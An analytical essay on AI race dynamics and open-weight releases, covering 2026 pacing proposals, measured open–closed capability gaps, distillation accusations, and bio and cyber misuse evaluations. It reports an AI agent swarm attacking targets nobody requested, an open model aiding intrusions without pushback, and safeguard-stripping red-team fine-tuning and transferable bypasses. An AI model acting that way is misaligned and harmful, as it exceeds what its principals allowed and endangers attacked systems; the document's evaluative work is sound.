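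Sharing can also be part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, considered a leader that shares some discoveries with a follower in return for the follower's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries are not secretly using it to build weapons. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it. A leader that releases its weights publicly can no longer trade them for restraint, because every rival gets them however it behaves.

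### The attempt to slow the race in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

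He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's worry that some safety work has to wait until the AI is nearly finished. Extra time is most valuable for safety near the end of the race, when close rivals make it hardest for a developer to slow down.

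Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law made this difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

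Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whether or not others did the same, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. We would expect this from the race model, since accepting evaluators barely reduces a developer's lead, while slowing down could eliminate it. The evaluators might still matter a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that teams could escape the race to the bottom by agreement, but no team can safely rely on an agreement without a way to check that the others are keeping it.

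Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give society more time to prepare for each release but would do nothing about dangerous systems inside the laboratories. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These statements committed the three men to little, since none of them promised to slow down if the others did not.

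Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). In the race model, that position is close to an enmity of 1. The state newspaper China Daily described the proposal as an attempt to blunt China's progress and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). But it also called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone.

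China Daily had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei combined his call for restraint with measures against China, which he said could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. A larger lead would give American companies more time to work on safety, but such measures may also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

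Other critics thought Amodei was part of the problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race would lead to terrible outcomes but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The leading company would certainly profit from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position. It would also have the best safety reason to want one, because the leader's precautions suffer when a rival gets close. So we can't learn much about Amodei's motives from Anthropic's position, but Karpf is right that the leader should not write the rules.

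In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also defended a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices, but conceded that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic pushes others to race toward both superintelligence and better safety, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

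### Whether open models were to blame

OpenAI and Anthropic, which Alberto considers the two dominant companies at the frontier, keep the weights of their best models private, so the race that frightened Amodei was mostly between closed developers. This shows that keeping models private is not enough to prevent a race. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who claimed only that openness would make the race closer.

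Open models may still have put pressure on the developers ahead of them. Tom's Hardware reports that many users moved from expensive leading models to cheaper ones, including the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A closed developer that loses customers this way might hurry to release a better model because it can no longer charge much for its current one. Or it might have less money for research and slow down, as Bostrom thought could happen if openness made new ideas less profitable. Customers' choices alone do not show which effect was larger, or whether any developer skipped a safety test in response.

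Closed developers also help their rivals without meaning to. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but could not put them ahead. He did not want to ban open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic nevertheless did not sign the open letter supporting open weights that OpenAI and others signed that month (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*).

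Amodei preferred mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In the race model, these tests would set a minimum level of safety. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the minimum is 0.6, the leader can choose safety of 0.8, because the follower cannot cut safety far enough to overtake it. The risk falls from 0.6 to 0.2, whatever the level of enmity between them. If openness then halved the lead, the risk would rise only to 0.3. But this works only if the minimum binds everyone, and Amodei accepted that effective testing would have to include China.

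Without such an agreement, many Americans fear that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models, copying methods that have already worked and learning from what American researchers publish. If distillation and similar techniques are worth about six months of progress, and American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

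Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include that possibility, because the follower's capability in it is fixed regardless of what the leader does. If followers do depend on leaders this much, a leader can be more cautious than D/e suggests, provided that it does not publish what followers need to make further progress. Delaying the release of models would improve safety, though, only if the companies used the time for testing and did not just build the next model in private.

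## How long proprietary developers can keep a lead

A developer that keeps its work private gives up some outside help to gain a lead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the lead lasts. Several groups measured the gap in 2026, and most found that the best open-weight models were three to eight months behind the best closed ones.

### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, it measured the time since the leading model was last not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results,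 and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

The stricter figure is probably nearer the truth. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. Epoch also warns that closed developers do not always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose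 versions may perform worse.

In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with GPT-5.5 and found a much larger gap on a private test than on a public one. On the public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, which involves translating programs into other programming languages, they scored 42% and 78%.

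Skill at cyberattacks matters more for catastrophic risk than an average score does. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI has less confidence in the network results because it has few such networks, and it thinks its methods slightly underestimate what open models can do. It also warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made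 in April.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), the model ranked just behind the two best closed models on a widely used general index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the belief that Chinese models trail by six to eight months (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

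Kimi K3 was much less impressive at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it got through an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. When given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Still, it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged the model at least four months behind overall, with six as his median guess.

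Testers have since examined other skills and newer models. In September, Epoch AI added a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly to *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. In October, Barry repeated the cyber comparison for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated how many days open models took to match earlier closed models' scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

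| Published in 2026 | Tester | Subject | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | General | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| July | AISI | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| September | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | Best tested | About 7 |
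| October | Barry | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 (93 days) |
| December | Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 (177 days) |

These figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have matched, so they don't measure how long open models will take to match today's best. In June, GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index but was 9 points below Claude Fable 5, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a revised version of that index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. If the newest closed models have made an unusually large jump, the wait could be much longer than the measured gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models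 growing?* found that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3, matched GPT-4.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can sometimes rediscover a method without inside information. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which did much better on hard problems by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI did not publish the full training method, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first highly capable open model of this kind. Once researchers know that something works, they have a better idea of where to look. Closed developers also keep pace with one another. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both made large jumps in cyber ability in the same month.

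Published research shortens the search for training methods that work. The leading companies now publish little about how they train their models, but several open developers publish a lot. The leaders benefit from this published work too, because they can combine it with their own secret ideas.

Employees who leave a company, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, take knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. The company can stop them from taking files, but they still remember what they learned. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

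Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product without repeating any of the work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security according to the attackers a developer could probably keep out:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable state hackers;
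5. those states' highest-priority operations.

RAND thought the fifth level would take years to reach and would require help from government security agencies. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it claimed to protect the model's weights against most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That is close to RAND's third level but leaves out part of the insider threat. Google's safety framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations are not claims that Google has reached those levels.

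A determined government might steal a model and erase a lead that the developer believes it still has. This could be worse for safety than a public release, because a developer unaware of the theft may keep planning for months of testing. The leading companies evidently doubt that each can protect its models alone. They have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

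### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model. Anthropic said it traced the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and other technical records, but outsiders cannot check most of this evidence.

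In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, took up the complaint, accusing China of stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might sanction companies found guilty, according to Hindustan Times. The FBI accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. By November, officials had not punished any Chinese AI company, and a US government website had even used an Alibaba model.

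Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposed politicising trade and technology, but it was responding to a proposal that American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, not to the evidence about distillation.

Kimi K3's uneven performance may be indirect evidence that Moonshot distilled American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why the model is so weak at cyberattacks. If the American models refused to demonstrate attacks, Moonshot would have had no such answers to train on. But GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation, because in CAISI's tests it was about six months behind overall and only four months behind on cyberattacks. Kimi K3 might also look uneven because Moonshot trained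 it to do well on popular tests.

The accusations could be true even if distillation accounts for little of the Chinese developers' progress. Training on another model's answers is also common, and Ai2 does it openly. Nobody outside the companies has the data to determine how much progress the Chinese developers would have made without distillation.

Better defences against copying may partly protect a lead. Anthropic described new ones in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning steps that make a model's answers most useful to copy. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that these defences, along with tighter American controls on advanced chips, could widen the gap to nine months, but Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not support it so far.

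### Why having the weights is not enough

Hindustan Times reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. To overtake the leading companies, Anysphere would also have had to do many experiments and then a huge training run of its own, which few organisations have enough computing power to do.

Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes. That is the memory of 35 80-gigabyte processors, one of which is enough to run gpt-oss-120b. A medium-sized company could rent that many, but not enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers or run an enormous number of copies to do AI research. A thief who stole the best model in the world would still lack the leader's capacity to use it.

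This protects the leader's position much better than it protects the public, because someone who wants to carry out one attack does not need a data centre. At list prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Reaching a given level of ability also takes less and less computation. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one-eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and distillation may account for some of the reduction. But DeepSeek-V3 had already surpassed GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the computation, 21 months after GPT-4's release. In 2025 Epoch also found that models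 small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor matched the frontier within a year or less.

A company that keeps spending more can therefore stay in front for years, but it cannot keep any particular ability to itself for long. Staying in front helps much more if the danger comes from the most capable system than if it comes from a fixed ability, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The risk then depends on when people with bad intentions can get a model that is good enough, even if far better ones exist.

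### What a few months could buy

A closed developer with a six-month lead could test a finished model, repair some of its faults, warn governments and let defenders use it before attackers have anything similar. The six-month safety project in Bostrom's example would just about fit in that time, but Astral Codex Ten argues that preparing for superintelligence could take years of research. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for is also longer than any gap measured in 2026.

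Closed developers can use their whole lead over open models for safety only if they all slow down together. In Epoch's scores for late April, OpenAI's best released model had 159 points, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156, which are too close to rank with confidence. The best open-weight model had 152. If OpenAI had stopped for six months on its own, Google or Anthropic would probably have passed it well before an open developer did.

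A lead of a few months could matter far more if takeoff is fast. Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models but that "the months are denser now", because AI improves more each month. A six-month lead could last through the whole takeoff, so the leader would have a superintelligence before anyone else was close. A careful developer that knew how to control the system could then take precautions without losing the race, but if the developer was careless, no rival would be strong enough to stop what it had built.

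## How much released weights add to the risk of misuse

Since an attacker needs only a model that is good enough, a lead of a few months may not protect anyone for long. The argument that released weights could lead to mass murder has four premises:

1. The model can help someone kill a very large number of people.
2. Its safeguards do not stop people who have the weights.
3. Some of those people want to cause harm on that scale.
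4. The model's help was what they lacked.

The second premise is the least disputed, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The fourth is easy to overlook. A model can answer questions about a dangerous virus, but it cannot supply the laboratory, materials and manual skill that an attacker also needs.

The premises also apply differently to biology and cyberattacks. In biology, the model mostly advises a person, who then has to do the work. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself, so the attacker may need little beyond the weights and some hardware. But an engineered virus could more plausibly kill millions of people than a cyberattack could, unless the attack shut down something like the power supply for a long time.

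### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for measuring marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, and proposed six steps for estimating it. A model that gives accurate information about a deadly pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on the internet. The cyber example in the table is mostly theirs, and the biological one applies the same steps to a novice.

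| Step | A novice tries to make a known dangerous virus | A hacker looks for flaws in software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Someone with little training asks a model to guide the laboratory work | A person, group or state uses a model to search for flaws automatically |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Much of the science is public, but few people have the skill and equipment | Attackers already have automated tools, and one flaw may be enough |
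| 3. Describe the existing defences | Controls on dangerous materials, police work, public health services | Several layers of security, rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet | Find out whether open models do better than existing tools, and whether attackers use them |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Slowly, since new vaccines and treatments take time | Faster, since defenders can run the same models and repair what they find |
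| 6. State the uncertainties | Whether knowledge or practical skill is the main obstacle | Whether defenders will keep better tools than attackers |

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in the cybersecurity example to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to find software flaws automatically. They also based this judgment on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

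They then checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, from fraud to biological weapons, and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They concluded that those studies had not shown that open models increased the risk of misuse, not that the studies were wrong. On biology, they cited two experiments in which people with a language model did not get significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than people with the internet alone. They added that a lack of information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

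The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits. It also cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Small steps toward a dangerous model

A few months earlier, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had emphasized future models. They accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks begin. But they expected some later models to be too dangerous to release, at least until society was better prepared for them.

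The two groups disagree more about who has to prove what than about the facts. Kapoor and colleagues wanted people who claim that open models add risk to show it. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess a model's dangers before releasing it, including the dangers of versions that other people might make by altering it. Waiting for proof of harm is a bad policy if nobody can recall the model afterwards. But a developer can hardly prove that no one will ever find a way to misuse a model, so demanding very strict proof of safety would stop almost every release.

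Comparing each new model only with earlier ones can also hide how much the total risk has grown. Suppose that every release raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the best open model already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after eight releases the chance has more than doubled, and after 24 it is nearly ten times what it was. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave a similar warning about releases by OpenAI and other developers, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

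The framework avoids this problem if people follow it closely, since its second step is to consider a world without any open models. The problem arises when a developer compares its model only with a rival's latest release. That comparison helps determine whether one developer acting alone would make any difference by withholding its weights, but a government that can restrain all developers should consider the total risk that open models add.

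### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers had usually tested an open-weight model's safety by counting how often it refused dangerous requests. They could learn little from this about what an attacker could do with an altered copy. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the most dangerous version of it they could.

They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model until it refused almost nothing, and trained it further in biology and hacking competitions. They then compared it with o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service, and with open-weight models from three Chinese companies.

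OpenAI rates a model's biological ability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had rated o3 below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open-weight model at biology, but on most tests another open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

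The extra training barely improved the altered model's hacking. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. The altered model ran out of time, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising ideas, which are general weaknesses that a little more hacking training does not fix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

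This was a much better test than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their training material was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. However, they did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those already were, and gpt-oss may have added even less risk than it seemed to.

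Their reassuring finding that open models are no better than o3 is also out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High capability in biology. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. This does not prove that GLM-5.2 would count as High, because a model can match another overall and still be weaker at biology.

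### The open-weight models of 2026

In its full assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model would help develop software for breaking into computers and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. It seemed harder to trick with cleverly worded requests than other Chinese open-weight models. This resistance may discourage a casual user, but not someone who runs a private copy and removes the safeguards.

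The British and American testers found the same willingness in Kimi K3, which helped with break-ins "without pushback", as The Decoder put it. In the simulated network attack, it averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. Four closed models had completed the whole attack in earlier tests, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. According to TechInformed, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

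Irregular, a private tester, reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable over a long attack than GLM-5.2, which solved none of the challenges in one of the company's sets. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

Breaking into a small company's network is far less harmful than causing mass death. Still, the tests weaken the 2024 conclusion that open models add little to cyber risk, because an attacker can now have a model carry out a long series of steps that used to require a skilled person. But the tests measure what the model can do in a simulation, and the conclusion also depended on what attackers actually do and how defenders respond.

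Moonshot planned to release the weights only four days after the agencies published their assessment, as Park (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. Four days is enough time to warn people, but not to repair many of the systems the model could attack.

CAISI's biology finding on GLM-5.2 is about which questions the model will answer. It does not show how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

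### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove safeguards added after training, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

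Their strictest filter was a list of keywords, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In a gentler version, used for the last part of the training text, a small AI model read the documents the keywords caught and put back the harmless ones. Running that small model took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the missing biology, they did no better than guessing when they could not compare the possible answers.

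The team then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments).

An attacker with enough computers to run 10,000 training steps can easily run more. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material would be harder. They note that a fairly harmless set of documents and test questions on related subjects cost more than $200,000 to produce. Collecting the material might be difficult for a terrorist but would not be for a government.

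A bigger weakness of filtering is that a model can use knowledge it never learned if someone gives it the relevant text. Other safeguards helped against this, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained them and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the text, the attacker could read it directly, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a model may be able to explain a scientific paper that the attacker would not understand.

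Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model needs particular facts to answer questions about a virus, and those facts appear in a small share of its training text. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which a developer could not remove without ruining the model.

Even in biology, a partial filter may achieve little. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. A thorough filter might do more, but O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs only on small, fairly weak models. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

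### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to test whether a model supplies what an attacker lacks is to have people attempt the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and the judges did not know which group each participant was in.

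The trial used closed models without the extra filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it is a reasonable guide to what novices could do with an open-weight model of the same ability.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at keeping human cells alive (69% against 55%), though this difference might also be due to chance. The AI group also got further through the work, with a larger share reaching each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

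When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The models were less useful than their scores on written biology tests would suggest. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

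The trial was too small to show that AI does not help, though people sometimes describe such results as proof of that. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. The trial does count against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase in what an average novice could do with the models of 2025.

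### Rare attackers are not average novices

Models have improved much since that summer, and people are more used to working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. We would learn more from repeating the trial with current models than from another written test.

A larger trial of the same kind would still not test the potential attackers of most concern. Most of the participants were undergraduates, whereas a real attacker might be a trained biologist with a grievance, or a government that has laboratories and staff but lacks some crucial knowledge. Someone who knows the subject can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model might help them much more than it helped the students. But an attack would also be harder than the trial in some ways, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker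 would have to set one up and obtain the materials without anyone noticing.

A modest average effect can also matter a great deal if the harm is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year try to start an epidemic that would kill a million, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely, it would add 4,200 deaths a year on average. But if each attempt had only a one in 10 million chance, the same model would add about four. The trial gives a rough idea of the multiplier for one laboratory task, but nobody has a good estimate of the chance of success without the model.

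Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten takes some comfort from how ineffective biological attackers have been so far. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-government groups, the median attack killed no one. Alexander expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects the first sign to be a small attack that kills one or two more people than it would have without AI. He thinks governments would panic and ban open weights long before anyone could wipe out a city.

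He raises the strongest objection himself, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while the models are only slightly dangerous. He replies that better AI will probably also make attacks more frequent, and that a wave of hacking would alarm governments first. He may be right, but a ban after a small first attack would stop only new releases, and people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. The warning would come too late if the model used in that attack could also help a more skilled person carry out a much larger one.

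### Misuse of hosted models

Keeping the weights private does not prevent misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a hosted model is safe and recommended examining how well its safeguards work. Users can often trick a model into answering, or hide what they want the answer for. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find the flaws in a program, and the developer cannot always tell them apart.

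The developer of a hosted model can at least watch for misuse and ban users, which the developer of an open model cannot do. But if Anthropic is right that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, banning an account does not always stop the person behind it from using the model.

Strict safeguards also burden honest users. Astral Codex Ten complains about how quickly Claude Fable "seizes up" when someone asks it about biology. Both biologists and bioterrorists can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model.

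Some use of open-weight models can still be supervised, because many people use them through companies that host them. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies to monitor use. This might cover a fair number of the people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3, since few own the necessary hardware. A careful attacker could avoid the monitoring by running a private copy on ordinary rented cloud computers.

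Released weights can make even closed models less safe. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used open models to develop a way around the models' safeguards, and found that it also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The risk added by releasing a model's weights depends partly on how well closed developers prevent misuse of their own services. If an attacker could easily get the same help from a hosted model, releasing a similar one adds little risk. As safeguards on hosted models improve, an attacker gains more from an open model with the same capabilities.

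## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

An open-weight model is available both to attackers and to the people they would attack. In 2015 Altman expected the good majority to use AI to contain the occasional bad actor. Whether they can depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. If one person can release a virus that a million well-meaning people cannot stop, it hardly matters that the defenders have the same model and outnumber the attacker.

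### How the balance changes as both sides improve

AI has no single balance between attack and defence, because the balance differs between kinds of attack. One way to measure it is to compare each side's costs. If an army must spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, pointed out that the balance can change when both sides spend more, even if their relative spending stays the same. For example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so spending twice as much to wall the whole border gives far more than twice the protection.

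They applied similar reasoning to hackers who look for software flaws that nobody else has found. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them, and the defenders, searching independently, find and repair D of them. On average the attacker is left with

A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that still work. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws if both sides improve equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
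|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | About 1 |

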